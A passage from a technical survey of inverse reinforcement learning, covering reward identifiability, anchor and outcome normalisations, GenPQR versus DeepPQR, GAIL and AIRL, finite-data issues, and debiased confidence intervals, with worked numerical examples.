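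Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) use a related shortcut in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which recovers rewards for many experts who share an environment. They explicitly assume that every expert's true reward satisfies the chosen normalisation, and they observe that the normalised reward is an affine function of the log policy. If the experts' log-odds are all mixtures of a few shared patterns, an analyst can convert each pattern into a reward once and then mix the results. With 128 experts, this was up to 13 times as fast as running GenPQR separately for each.

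The method gains this speed by converting log-odds instead of log-probabilities, which omits a term that depends on the state. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the omission may matter when actions affect the next state, although it made little or no difference to reward recovery in their direct comparison. It makes a large difference in the two-state example. If staying is both the anchor and the reference action for the log-odds, the method gives a reward of 1.10 for moving, as the faulty lemma does.

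### Estimating the reward from a finite record

The analyst can solve the linear equation directly when there are few states. With continuous states, DeepPQR (the method of Geng and colleagues) and GenPQR both solve it by repeated regression, but they use the data differently.

DeepPQR first estimates the expert policy, using any method that gives action probabilities. It then estimates the anchor's soft Q by applying

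Q(s,a₀) = g(s) + γ E[Q(s',a₀) − log π(a₀|s') | s,a₀]

repeatedly. Each round fits a neural network to the right-hand side, using only the transitions in which the expert took the anchor. The log-odds then give the soft Q of the other actions. A final regression estimates the expected soft value of the next state, which the method discounts and subtracts from Q to get the reward.

An error in the anchor action's estimated Q affects the recovered reward for every action. Geng and colleagues show that if the estimate is off by φ(s) in each state, the recovered reward is off by a potential-shaping term, φ(s) − γ E[φ(s')], even if everything else is exact.

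GenPQR estimates Q_μ from all the transitions, whichever action the expert took:

1. Estimate log π(a|s) with a classifier, and start with Q_μ equal to zero.
2. For each recorded transition, compute log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_b μ(b|s') Q_μ(s',b) from the current estimate.
3. Regress these numbers on the state and action to get a new estimate of Q_μ, and return to step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. Subtract the average of Q_μ under μ in each state and add g(s).

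The last step is simple arithmetic, so GenPQR needs no separate regression for the reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the two methods in a simulated environment adapted from Geng and colleagues' work. States have five continuous dimensions, there are five actions, and γ is 0.9. Each recorded run lasts ten steps, and the anchor's true reward is zero. Both methods received the same estimated policy and used neural networks for the later steps. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions, with errors measured against the true rewards in new test states:

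| Recorded runs | Times the expert took the anchor | DeepPQR mean squared error | GenPQR mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage was largest when there were few anchor transitions. With 2,500 runs and a common anchor, each method's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with the true rewards. GenPQR also took about 30% less time in each setting.

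With 2,500 runs, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut the number of transitions that used the anchor action from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

The choice of regression and classification tools also made a big difference. In the earlier 1,000-run comparison of methods that shared a policy estimate, GenPQR had the lowest error, 0.63, and DeepPQR had an error of 0.79. GenPQR's error fell to 0.37 when an ordinary classifier estimated the policy. But when boosted decision trees replaced neural networks for the Q regression, its error was 1.07, worse than DeepPQR's.

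The last experiment tested the outcome-based normalisation with 20 actions. One dataset contained 2,500 runs of states and actions without rewards, and the other contained states and noisy outcomes without actions. With 100 runs of outcome data, GenPQR's error was 0.452, about the same as its error of 0.443 with the zero-reward anchor and no outcome data. With 5,000 runs, the error fell to 0.210 and was below the anchor version's in all 100 repetitions. DeepPQR's error was 2.253. When GenPQR received the true policy and the true average rewards, so that it only had to estimate Q_μ, its error was 0.097.

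In all these simulations, the anchor's true reward was zero and the outcomes averaged to the reward, so the results show how accurately each method recovers a reward when its normalisation is correct.

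## Do adversarial training or state-only rewards remove the ambiguity?

An anchor or an average reward has to come from outside the choice data. Machine-learning researchers have often tried to do without one, either by learning the test functions or by assuming the reward depends only on the state. Learning the test functions does not reduce the ambiguity. The state-only assumption can remove it, but only in some environments and only if the assumption is true.

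### Learning the test function

Fixed features can miss a mismatch, as when matching minutes saved gave route frequencies of 49.5%, 31% and 19.5% for an expert who chose 60%, 10% and 30%. Adversarial imitation uses a test function h that the analyst trains to make the gap

E_expert[Σ_t γ^t h(s_t,a_t)] − E_π[Σ_t γ^t h(s_t,a_t)]

as large as possible, while training the policy π to make it small. If h can take any values from −1 to 1, the largest gap in the route example is 0.42. It comes from setting h to 1 for A and C and to −1 for B.

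Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that feature matching is a special case. If h must be a weighted sum of features, with squared weights that add up to at most 1, the largest gap is the distance between the two lists of feature totals.

Let ρ(s,a) be a policy's occupation measure, its discounted count of visits to each state–action pair. The gap is the sum of h(s,a) times the difference between the expert's ρ and the learner's. If h can be any function, the gap is zero for every h only if the two measures are equal. Dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over actions gives π(a|s), so a learner that matches the expert's measure exactly also reproduces the expert's policy.

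The maximum-entropy problem then has one constraint for each state–action pair, and the multiplier on that constraint is the pair's reward. Ho and Ermon conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of matching visit frequencies. The multipliers are not unique, however, because some of the constraints are redundant. Every policy's measure satisfies

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} p(s|s',a') ρ(s',a')

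in each state, where p₀(s) is the probability of starting there. Multiplying by any c(s) and adding up the states shows that the total of

(c(s) − γ E[c(s')]) ρ(s,a)

is the same for every policy. This is potential shaping again, so adding a shaping term to h never changes the gap.

In the shop, the expert's measure is 0.2 for staying out, 0.8 for going in, and 0.36 each for buying and leaving. The first two always sum to 1, and the last two always sum to 0.9 times the figure for going in, so two of the four constraints are redundant.

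### GAIL replaces the gap with a classifier

Exact matching works badly with a finite record of the expert's behaviour, because most state–action pairs in a large environment never appear in the record and an exact match would prevent the learner from visiting them. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, penalises mismatches more smoothly by training a classifier to separate the expert's state–action pairs from the learner's.

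Let D(s,a) be the classifier's estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two sources the other way round.) Training maximises

E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

For each pair, setting the derivative to zero gives

D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

For example, if the expert chooses A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and the learner chooses evenly, D is 0.60 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.38 for C. The learner's policy then shifts towards pairs with a high D, and the classifier and policy updates alternate. With the best classifier, the objective equals a constant plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

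Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. On a four-legged "ant", matching a fixed class of features did worse than acting at random. GAIL needed few expert runs but a lot of simulated interaction, about as much as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

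### Reward moments and value moments

GAIL compares data from the expert's trajectories with data from the learner's own, whereas behaviour cloning compares their actions in the states that the expert visited. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains how much this difference can hurt the learner's performance.

Reward moments are the averages of a reward-like function along each policy's own trajectories. Value moments use functions that could be the long-run value of an action, and compare the expert's action with the learner's in the same state. If the function is the learner's own Q-function and the states come from the expert's record, the value gap equals the difference in total reward between the expert and the learner. The identity used to rewrite the likelihood gradient in the shop example has the same form.

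The two kinds of moment react differently to small errors. Suppose there are T steps, no discounting, and rewards between −1 and 1, and that the largest average gap per step is ε after scaling the test functions to a common size. Up to a constant factor, the learner's worst possible shortfall in total reward is:

| Moments matched | States compared | What training requires | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
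| Reward | Each policy's own | Running the learner | εT |
| Value | The expert's | Only the record | εT² |
| Value | The learner's | Running the learner and asking the expert what to do | εHT |

The extra T in the second row arises because one action can change the rewards on all later steps. Suppose an expert walks along a cliff for 100 steps and never falls, and that anyone who falls loses 1 on every step. A learner who steps off at the start 10% of the time differs from the expert on only one step of the expert's record, so the average gap is 0.1/100, or 0.001, but the learner loses 10 on average. With reward moments, the steps after a fall count too, so a gap of 0.001 allows a loss of only 0.1.

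H bounds how much a single action can change the total reward if the expert takes over afterwards. It is about 1 if the expert can quickly undo any mistake and about T at the cliff, where the expert's help comes too late.

Among methods that use only recorded expert behaviour, matching reward moments has the best guarantee, but Swamy and colleagues note that it can make the search much harder. With three actions per step and ten steps, there may be 59,049 paths to compare, whereas matching values at fixed states involves only 30 choices.

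All three bounds hold whichever reward in the allowed class is the expert's. This makes them useful for imitation, but it also means they can't identify the expert's reward. When ε is zero, the learner does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class.

### What is left after a perfect match

When the learner matches the expert, the two measures in GAIL's formula are equal and D is one half everywhere. The log-odds of D, which might seem to be a reward, are therefore zero for every action. Kang adds that fitting a Q alongside GAIL would not help, since matching visits constrains only an average of that Q's Bellman errors, and positive errors in some states can cancel negative ones in others.

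Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the classifier so that a score would remain. In their method, AIRL,

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the learned score. The log-odds are f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so a learner that maximises their total is maximising f plus entropy, with f as the reward.

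At a perfect match, the discriminator's output D is again one half, so exp f(s,a) = π(a|s). The score f is therefore the log-policy reward. The constrained estimator obtains the same reward without running a policy. Kang observes that the score contains no information beyond the action frequencies.

Other training methods can return a different reward without using more information about the expert's reward. Kang shows that shaping changes the objective of IQ-Learn, which fits Q directly without an adversary, only through a penalty on large rewards. In the one-step example, a very slight penalty on squared rewards would select 0.34, −0.17 and −0.58 because they have the smallest average square of all the rewards that fit. That is no reason to think they are the expert's rewards.

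### How AIRL tries to separate reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues saw that the log policy mixes reward with future value, and restricted the score to

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γ h(s') − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward and h the soft value. The paper proves that g and h recover these, up to constants, if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently linked.

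Suppose a cat spends each hour in the kitchen or the bedroom, and chooses the bedroom for the next hour 75% of the time from either room. Let γ be 0.9. At a perfect match, the scores for choosing the bedroom and the kitchen are log 0.75 and log 0.25. From the kitchen, g(s) and h(s) are the same for both choices, so

0.9 (h(bedroom) − h(kitchen)) = log 3 = 1.10

and the two values of h differ by 1.22. The score for choosing the bedroom is the same from either room, so g − h must be the same in both rooms too. The bedroom's reward is therefore higher than the kitchen's by 1.22.

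Kang's proof for any number of states uses the same comparisons. Let Δ = h − V and δ = g − r be the errors in the recovered value and reward. Subtracting the true formula for the log policy from the fitted score leaves

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γ Δ(s') = 0

for every possible transition. If a state has two possible successors, Δ must be equal at both. If chains of such comparisons link all the states, Δ is a constant c and δ is (1 − γ)c.

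In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the separation often helped when the environment changed. When they moved the wall in a maze, a state-only reward learned in the original maze still led an agent to the goal, while rewards that could depend on the action led it along the old path, which was now blocked. When they disabled two of the ant's legs, a policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy trained with GAIL on the intact ant.

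### What fails without each condition

If g can depend on the action rather than only on the state, any h gives a perfect fit, because g can equal the log-policy reward shaped by h. In the cat's house, setting h to zero would make both rooms equally good and give choosing the bedroom a reward 1.10 higher than choosing the kitchen.

Restricting g does not help if the true reward depends on the action. Suppose neither room has any reward of its own, but someone gives the cat a treat worth 1.10 whenever it chooses the bedroom. The cat still chooses the bedroom 75% of the time. AIRL would fit these choices perfectly but wrongly assign the bedroom a reward 1.22 higher than the other room.

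AIRL's exact fit relies on deterministic transitions, because its score includes h(s'), while the log policy does not depend on where the action happens to lead. Suppose the doors sometimes jam, so that either choice can leave the cat in either room. An exact fit then requires h to be equal in both rooms, but this gives both choices the same score, which cannot produce a 75/25 split.

Using the expected value of h(s') fixes this problem, and Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that estimates this expectation with a learned transition model. The reward may still be ambiguous. Drawing on Cao and colleagues, Kang gives the necessary and sufficient condition for identifying a state-only reward up to a constant: if a function c has the same expected next value E[c(s')] for every action in each state, then c must be constant.

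State-only rewards do not always remove the ambiguity. In one example with three rooms, one action always leads to room 2 and the other leads to room 1 or room 3 with equal probability. A softmax policy chooses both actions equally often if every room has a reward of 0, and also if rooms 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of −10, 0 and 10, because in both cases the average reward of rooms 1 and 3 equals the reward of room 2.

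Theorem 5.1 in Fu and colleagues' paper does not require deterministic transitions, and these rooms are a counterexample to it. The proof treats equal expected values over the next states as if they were equal values at each next state. Their separate theorem about AIRL does assume deterministic transitions.

Random transitions are often varied enough in practice to remove all ambiguity except a constant. Fu and colleagues recovered the true state-only reward up to a constant in an environment with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. Comparing the actions in each state gives 48 equations for the 16 values of c, and normally only a constant c would satisfy them all.

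**A connected and covered graph.** Suppose a commuter spends every day at one of two offices and every evening at one of two restaurants. One state leads to either office and another leads to either restaurant, but no state leads to both an office and a restaurant, so the two groups are not connected. Adding 5 to the reward of each restaurant changes no choice, because the commuter eats out every evening anyway. The choices can show which restaurant the commuter prefers, but not whether they prefer evenings to days.

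A starting state that the expert never returns to causes a similar problem. Every policy collects that state's reward exactly once, so the reward cannot affect any decision.

**An exact optimum.** Before the policies match, an unrestricted AIRL score with the best classifier is

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

where ρ(s) is the discounted number of visits to the state. Suppose the learner enters the shop half the time instead of 80%. The expert visits the inside 1.6 times as often, so the scores for both actions there are too high by log 1.6, or 0.47. This apparent liking for being inside disappears once the learner catches up. Adversarial training can also cycle or stall before it reaches that point. Fu and colleagues found that rewards from the end of training tended to suit only the latest policy, and mixed in samples from the previous 20 rounds to reduce the problem.

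### Which environments identify more

A deadline can relax these requirements, because the expert's choices change as it approaches. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic problems with a known starting state, a deadline and a reward that stays the same over time but may depend on the action as well as the state.

Whether a deadline identifies the reward depends on a graph with a node for each state–action pair and an arrow to each pair that can come next. If every node can be reached from every other, a long enough deadline identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. "Long enough" means at least 2T₀ steps, where T₀ is a number of steps after which the expert could be at any node. All the commuter's cycles have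 even lengths, so a deadline would not help.

An action that leaves the expert in place creates a cycle of length one, which is enough to make the graph aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist inferring a mouse's preferences from its path through a maze should let the mouse stay still.

Without a deadline, state-only rewards can remain ambiguous even when the graph is aperiodic. Suppose a mouse runs from room 1 to room 2 to room 3 and back to room 1, with a shortcut from room 1 to room 3. The laps have lengths 3 and 2, so the graph is aperiodic. But without a deadline, the record contains only how often the mouse takes the shortcut, and that single frequency cannot determine the two differences between the three room rewards.

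Kim and colleagues left the case of random transitions largely open. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) give a test that covers it. They treat the rewards and the soft values at every time step as unknowns in one linear system, then check whether adding a constant to every reward is the only change that preserves the policy. A 5-by-5 grid with a 15-step deadline passed, even though moves went astray 10% of the time. It failed when they made it impossible to stay in the same square. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move then changes colour, so the agent alternates between colours just as the commuter alternates between offices and restaurants.

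### When is a state-only reward credible?

Assuming that rewards depend only on the state suits tasks such as reaching a place or keeping a room warm. It is much less plausible when actions available in the same state have different costs. In Rust's bus example, the operator pays for a new engine only when it replaces the old one, so the reward must depend on the action. An anchor action allows for this, but it requires one known reward per state.

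The cat's choices can sometimes refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. In the cat's house, a state-only reward under the softmax model implies the same chance of choosing the bedroom from either room, because the choice affects only where the cat goes next. If the cat chose the bedroom 75% of the time from the kitchen and 90% from the bedroom, no state-only reward could explain it. Equal chances would not confirm the assumption, as the example with the treats shows.

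A poor fit can also be a warning. On a simulated running task where the expert scored 1,811, Fu and colleagues' AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward but 892 with a state-only one.

An analyst could try to make any reward state-only by adding the previous state and action to the current state. The reward for an action would then arrive one step later, divided by γ to make up for the delay. But because each enlarged state includes the previous state, enlarged states with different previous states never share a predecessor. The graph therefore splits into a separate group for each original state, and each group can have its own constant, which leaves one unknown number per original state, as before.

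## What can finite data and rarely chosen actions support?

In most examples so far, the analyst knew the expert's action frequencies exactly. A real record contains a limited number of choices, and some actions may appear rarely or never.

Suppose an expert chooses between two actions with no later consequences and takes the first one 20 times out of 20. Let θ be the first action's reward minus the second's. The softmax rule gives the first action a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), so the log-likelihood is −20 log(1 + exp(−θ)). This is −2.54 when θ is 2, −0.36 when θ is 4 and −0.05 when θ is 6. It keeps rising towards zero as θ grows, so no finite value of θ fits best.

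An expert with a gap below 1.82 would choose the first action less than 86% of the time, and so would choose it 20 times in a row less than 5% of the time. A record of 20 such choices is therefore good evidence that the gap is at least about 1.82, but it sets no upper limit.

### When a finite fit exists

In this example, the expert's average for the first action is 1, but softmax policies with finite rewards can reach only averages strictly between 0 and 1. With several features, the totals that policies can achieve fill a convex region. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a softmax policy for a bounded reward gives every action positive probability, so its totals are never on the region's edge. Some finite set of weights matches the expert's totals if and only if those totals are inside the region. If some combination of features has the same total under every policy, the region is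 flat in that direction, and "inside" means inside the flat region.

To see why, move the weights a long way in some direction ξ. The loss g(θ), which is minus the log-likelihood with unlimited data, eventually changes at the rate

max_π ξ·μ(π) − ξ·μ_E

If some policy collects more of ξ than the expert does, this rate is positive and the loss eventually rises. Otherwise, the loss never rises, and it keeps falling unless every policy collects the same amount of ξ.

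Checking the features one at a time can miss the problem. Suppose an expert takes route A 30% of the time and B 70%, and never takes C. The features are minutes saved and an indicator for B. The averages, 1.3 and 0.7, are each well inside their feature's range, but no policy that saves 1.3 minutes takes B more than 70% of the time, so the pair is on the edge of what policies can achieve. Driving C's probability to zero while keeping A and B in a 30 to 70 ratio requires both weights to grow without limit. Software that stops after a fixed number of steps will return large weights that depend on when it stopped.

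When outcomes are random, the recorded totals can even fall outside the region. Suppose the risky action pays 4 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, and the safe one pays 0. Every policy then has an expected payoff between −0.5 and 0. If the expert takes the risky action in four of ten runs and wins once, the average payoff is 0.1. The chance of at least one win in four tries is 34%. No policy can match that average, so the weight on payoff grows without limit and the fitted policy stops taking the risky action, which the expert took 40% of the time.

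Maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions avoids this because it uses the known odds instead of the realised payoffs. It gives −0.5θ = log(0.4/0.6), so the weight θ is 0.81. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two methods agree on any finite record when transitions are deterministic. But with random transitions the likelihood is not concave in general, so a search may stop at a point that is not the maximum, while feature matching is still convex.

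### Penalties match the moments approximately

Analysts usually prevent infinite weights by subtracting a penalty, such as (λ/2)θ², from the log-likelihood. For the 20 identical choices, setting the derivative to zero gives

20 × (1 − fitted probability of the first action) = λθ

| λ | Reward gap | Fitted probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 89.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.91 | 98.0% |
| 0.01 | 5.83 | 99.7% |

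Every row has the same record, so the penalty determines the gap. Held-out choices will not help to pick λ, because they are all the first action too and so always fit better with a smaller penalty. The meaning of λ also depends on a convention. Tran and colleagues, for example, penalise the average log-likelihood instead of the sum, and under that convention a λ of 1 would give a gap of only 0.40 here.

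With many features and an averaged log-likelihood, the first-order condition becomes

μ_E − μ(π_θ) = λθ

The fitted policy now misses each moment by an amount proportional to its weight. The same policy solves a modified maximum-entropy problem, which drops the requirement to match exactly and maximises

H(π) − |μ(π) − μ_E|² / (2λ)

so a smaller λ makes mismatches more expensive. A penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights instead allows each moment to miss by up to λ. With a tolerance of 0.05, the 20 choices give a fitted probability of 95% and a gap of log 19 = 2.94. Such a tolerance is easier to justify than a bare λ because the analyst can compare it with sampling error: an expert who takes the first action 95% of the time will produce 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time.

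Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theory caps the length of the weight vector, which guarantees that a finite fit exists. But for the 20 identical choices, the fitted gap would equal the cap.

More data can reduce the penalty's influence. If the expert takes the second action 100 times in 10,000 choices, penalties of 1 and 0.1 on the summed log-likelihood give gaps of 4.55 and 4.59, close to the unpenalised 4.60. But more data doesn't reduce the influence in directions where shaping leaves the likelihood flat. In the shop example with features for going in and being inside, a squared penalty gives weights near 0.42 and 0.38 however long the record is, because they are the smallest weights that fit.

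### Rare actions make the logarithm unstable

The log-policy reward needs no weights, but it has the same difficulty with rare actions. If the expert takes an action with probability π in some state and the record contains n choices there, the standard error of the estimated log-probability is approximately

√((1 − π)/(nπ))

With 1,000 recorded choices, the standard error of an action's estimated log-probability is 0.03 if the expert takes the action half the time and 0.31 if the expert takes it 1% of the time. An action with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in the record, in which case its estimated reward is minus infinity.

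A model can match a policy closely and still estimate rewards badly. If an action's true probability is 0.001 and the model gives it 0.0001, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted policies can be as small as 0.0014, but the action's estimated reward is too low by 2.30.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests clipping, which replaces very small estimated probabilities with a floor. As with the penalty, the analyst's setting determines the reward of a never-chosen action, which is −4.61 with a floor of 0.01 and −6.91 with a floor of 0.001.

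Later steps can magnify an error in one action's probability. In the two-state example with staying as the anchor, the reward for moving depends on ten times the log-probability of staying. Estimating that probability as 0.24 instead of 0.25 changes the reward for moving from 7.34 to 7.76.

### States missing from the record

If the record contains no choices in some state, every policy there has the same likelihood, and so does every log-policy reward. The rewards of actions that lead to that state are then uncertain too. Suppose an analyst knows that 80% of people enter a shop but not what they do inside. Let staying out and leaving without buying both have a reward of zero, and let γ be 0.9. If half of those inside leave without buying, the reward for entering is 0.76. If 10% do, it is −0.69, and if 90% do, it is 1.29. The analyst can conclude only that the reward for entering is below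 1.39.

A linear reward fitted in visited states also assigns rewards to unvisited states, but those rewards are only as reliable as the assumption that the same weights apply there.

Tran and colleagues fill the gaps with data from other experts, assuming that everyone's log-odds are mixtures of a few shared patterns. For example, suppose there is a single pattern, so that one expert's log-odds are always a fixed multiple of another's. In room 1, the first expert's log-odds between two actions are 0.5 and the second's are 1.0. Only the first expert visits room 2, where that expert's log-odds are 0.8, so the second's must be 1.6 there.

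This works only if the experts who visit a state differ in enough ways to reveal every pattern. Tran and colleagues measure this with a coverage constant c₀. For each error in the log-odds that their estimator could plausibly make, they take its squared size on the visited expert–state pairs, weighting each pair by how often it occurs, and divide by its total squared size. The constant c₀ is the smallest of these ratios. If it is zero, some errors may be undetectable in the data.

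They tested the idea by deleting observations from the experts who revealed most about one pattern. Errors grew mainly in that pattern, and more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting those experts. They also measured the correlation between true and recovered rewards in states that only other experts had visited. With 128 experts, it was 0.88 on a driving task, 0.53 on a navigation task and 0.78 in a simulated recommender system. Fitting GenPQR to each expert separately gave 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18.

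### How fast the errors shrink

Several 2026 papers prove how quickly errors fall as the amount of data grows, but they bound different errors. In this table, n is the number of complete runs in the first two rows and the number of recorded transitions or choices in the last two.

| Method | Main assumptions | Error bounded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Fixed horizon; known, bounded features; independent runs; no flat directions | Reward weights: squared error, weighted by curvature | 1/n |
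| Feature matching | Same | Policy: divergence from the expert's trajectories, beyond that of the best policy in the class | 1/n |
| GenPQR | Correct normalisation; every action has at least some minimum probability; the record covers what the reference policy would do | Reward: root-mean-square error over the expert's states and actions | 1/√n, plus approximation error |
| Pooled experts | Finitely many states and actions; few shared patterns; c₀ above zero; known transitions; correct normalisation | Value of any policy in a known new environment | 1/√n |

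A 1/n rate for squared error is equivalent to a 1/√n rate for root-mean-square error. In both cases, four times as much data halves the typical error.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's feature-matching results hold with high probability once the record is long enough, and the required length grows as the curvature of the loss shrinks. The record doesn't have to cover every state, and the expert doesn't have to follow the softmax rule. If the expert doesn't follow it, the weights approach the best-fitting ones, but some policy error remains.

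Because the theorem weights errors by curvature, the same weighted error can correspond to different errors in the recovered weight. In the route example, the curvature is the variance of minutes saved. For an expert with a true weight of 0.466, the variance is 0.60, so the standard error of the weight after 100 choices is 0.13. An expert with a true weight of 3 nearly always takes the fastest route, so the variance is only 0.054 and the standard error is 0.43. The weighted error is about 1/100 for both experts, because errors count less when they barely affect behaviour.

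The constant in front of 1/n is an effective dimension, d*. At a temperature of 1, d* equals the number of features when transitions are deterministic and the softmax model is correct. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in that case, no estimator can generally beat this rate. Random outcomes can make d* much larger. For an expert with a payoff weight of 1 choosing between the safe and risky actions, d* is 15 instead of 1, because most of the variation in realised payoffs comes from the outcome rather than the choice.

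A small policy error also limits the error in value. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the trajectory divergence is 0.0002, the expert's average total reward differs from the fitted policy's by at most 0.01, for any such reward. A small divergence does not similarly limit the error in the recovered reward.

GenPQR's theorem does bound the reward error. With enough rounds of regression, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

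(√(C_μ C) / (1 − γ)) × (ε + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(p n)))

In the last factor, ε is the error that arises when the regression class cannot represent the required Q-functions. It is added to the sampling errors of the Q-function and the policy. d_Q and d_π measure how flexible the Q-function and policy models are, and p is the smallest action probability. The 1/√p appears because a policy estimate that fits well can still have large errors in its log-probabilities when some actions are rare.

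C_μ is the largest ratio of the reference policy's action probability to the expert's. It is 4 for an anchor the expert takes 25% of the time and 100 for one the expert takes 1% of the time. The coverage constant C multiplies C_μ by two further ratios, which compare the states in the record with those the reference policy would visit in the long run. The bound therefore grows in proportion to C_μ. Because the error is averaged over the expert's own choices, it can be large for an action the expert rarely takes even when the bound is small.

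Tran and colleagues bound the errors in log-odds, value and policy by quantities proportional to 1/(c₀√n). Their theorem assumes exact conversion of log-probabilities into rewards, but their main experiments used the faster shortcut of converting log-odds.

### Correcting an estimate and giving it a margin of error

Analysts often want a single number, such as the value of a policy, with a confidence interval. Flexible classifiers smooth or shrink their predictions, so computing the number from a classifier's estimate of log π introduces bias. This bias can be larger than the sampling error that an ordinary interval accounts for.

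Van der Laan and colleagues remove most of this bias by adding a correction. They first find a function α(s,a) that describes how the target responds to the reward: adding a small function h to the log-policy reward changes the target by E[α(S,A) h(S,A)]. If r̂ is the estimated log-policy reward, the reward part of the correction is the average over the record of

α(S,A) − Σ_a exp r̂(S,a) α(S,a)

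This is the mismatch in one moment, with α as the test function. If r̂ is too high by h, the uncorrected estimate is too high by about E[αh]. The fitted policy's average of α is too high by about the same amount, so the correction cancels the error up to terms of order h².

For example, suppose we want to estimate the log-policy reward of always taking A for the expert who chooses the three routes 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The true value is log 0.6 = −0.51. The model fitted to minutes saved matches the average of 1.3 minutes but gives A a probability of 0.495, so the uncorrected estimate is log 0.495 = −0.70. Here α is 1 divided by A's probability when the action is A, and zero otherwise. With the fitted probability, the correction is 0.6/0.495 − 1 = 0.21, which brings the estimate to −0.49.

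If the fitted policy had matched the frequency of A, this correction would have been zero. A fit that matches the moment for α needs no reward correction for that target, however badly it matches other moments. Matching minutes saved did not help because this target depends on a different moment. If the correction uses a separate sample, even a good fit will usually leave a small mismatch.

When choices have later consequences and the next-state probabilities are unknown, the estimate needs a second correction. For the value of a fixed policy, it is a weighted average of

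r̂(S,A) + γ V̂(S') − Q̂(S,A)

where Q̂ and V̂ are the policy's estimated ordinary values, without an entropy bonus. The weights compare how often the policy would reach each state and action, with later visits discounted, with how often they appear in the record. This corrects errors in the estimated future value, so matching the moment for α does not make it unnecessary. For averages of a normalised reward, the function α comes from van der Laan and colleagues' balance equation.

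Valid intervals require overlap, meaning that the probabilities of all actions and the densities of states and next states stay above some positive minimum. The densities must also have an upper limit. The analyst should estimate the policy, α and the value functions on different data from those used for the correction, or split the record into parts and alternate which parts are used for each step.

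As the number of observations n grows, the root-mean-square error in r̂ must also shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and the product of the errors in r̂ and α must shrink faster than n^(−1/2). The estimate of α can therefore improve slowly if the policy estimate is accurate enough to compensate. With 10,000 observations, for example, n^(−1/2) is 0.01, and errors of 0.05 in both r̂ and α have a product of 0.0025, well below that. The errors in the future-value terms must satisfy a similar product condition.

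Under these conditions, the corrected estimate is approximately normally distributed, and its large-sample variance is the smallest that any regular estimator can achieve without further assumptions. In van der Laan and colleagues' simulations, which had two-dimensional states and four actions, the 95% intervals contained the true value 90% to 97% of the time. The intervals account only for sampling error, so a wrong anchor reward would shift the estimate without widening the interval.

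The correction does not make rare actions easier to learn about. With 1,000 choices in one state, the 95% interval for an action's log-policy reward is about ±0.12 if the expert takes the action 20% of the time and ±0.62 if it's 1%. For the expert who made the same choice 20 times out of 20, putting the observed frequency into the standard-error formula gives a zero-width interval at 100%, even though a true probability of 90% would produce the same record about one time in eight.

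## When does a matching reward mispredict behaviour in new conditions?

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the conditions that produced the record, but forecasts usually concern other conditions, such as a new tax or a shop that stops selling something. All matching rewards fit the record equally well, so a forecast is safe only if it is the same under every one of them, as it always is for some changes.

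### Changes on which every matching reward agrees

Suppose that some actions become unavailable, while the discount factor and the next-state probabilities of the remaining actions stay the same. Take two matching rewards, r₁ and

r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s')]

When some actions are removed, the earlier proof that shaping leaves choices unchanged still works, with the soft value summed over only the remaining actions. Under r₂, the soft Q of every remaining action in state s is higher by the same amount, c(s). This amount cancels in the softmax formula, so both rewards predict the same new policy. Van der Laan and colleagues use this result to estimate the effect of withdrawing an option from a platform or restricting a menu of treatments.

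Suppose that buying becomes impossible in the shop, so a visitor can only leave. The log-policy, pleasant-entry and costly-entry rewards all predict that the share of people going in falls from 80% to 68% and that the expert's soft value outside falls by 0.46. An analyst who had only copied the expert's frequencies would still predict 80%.

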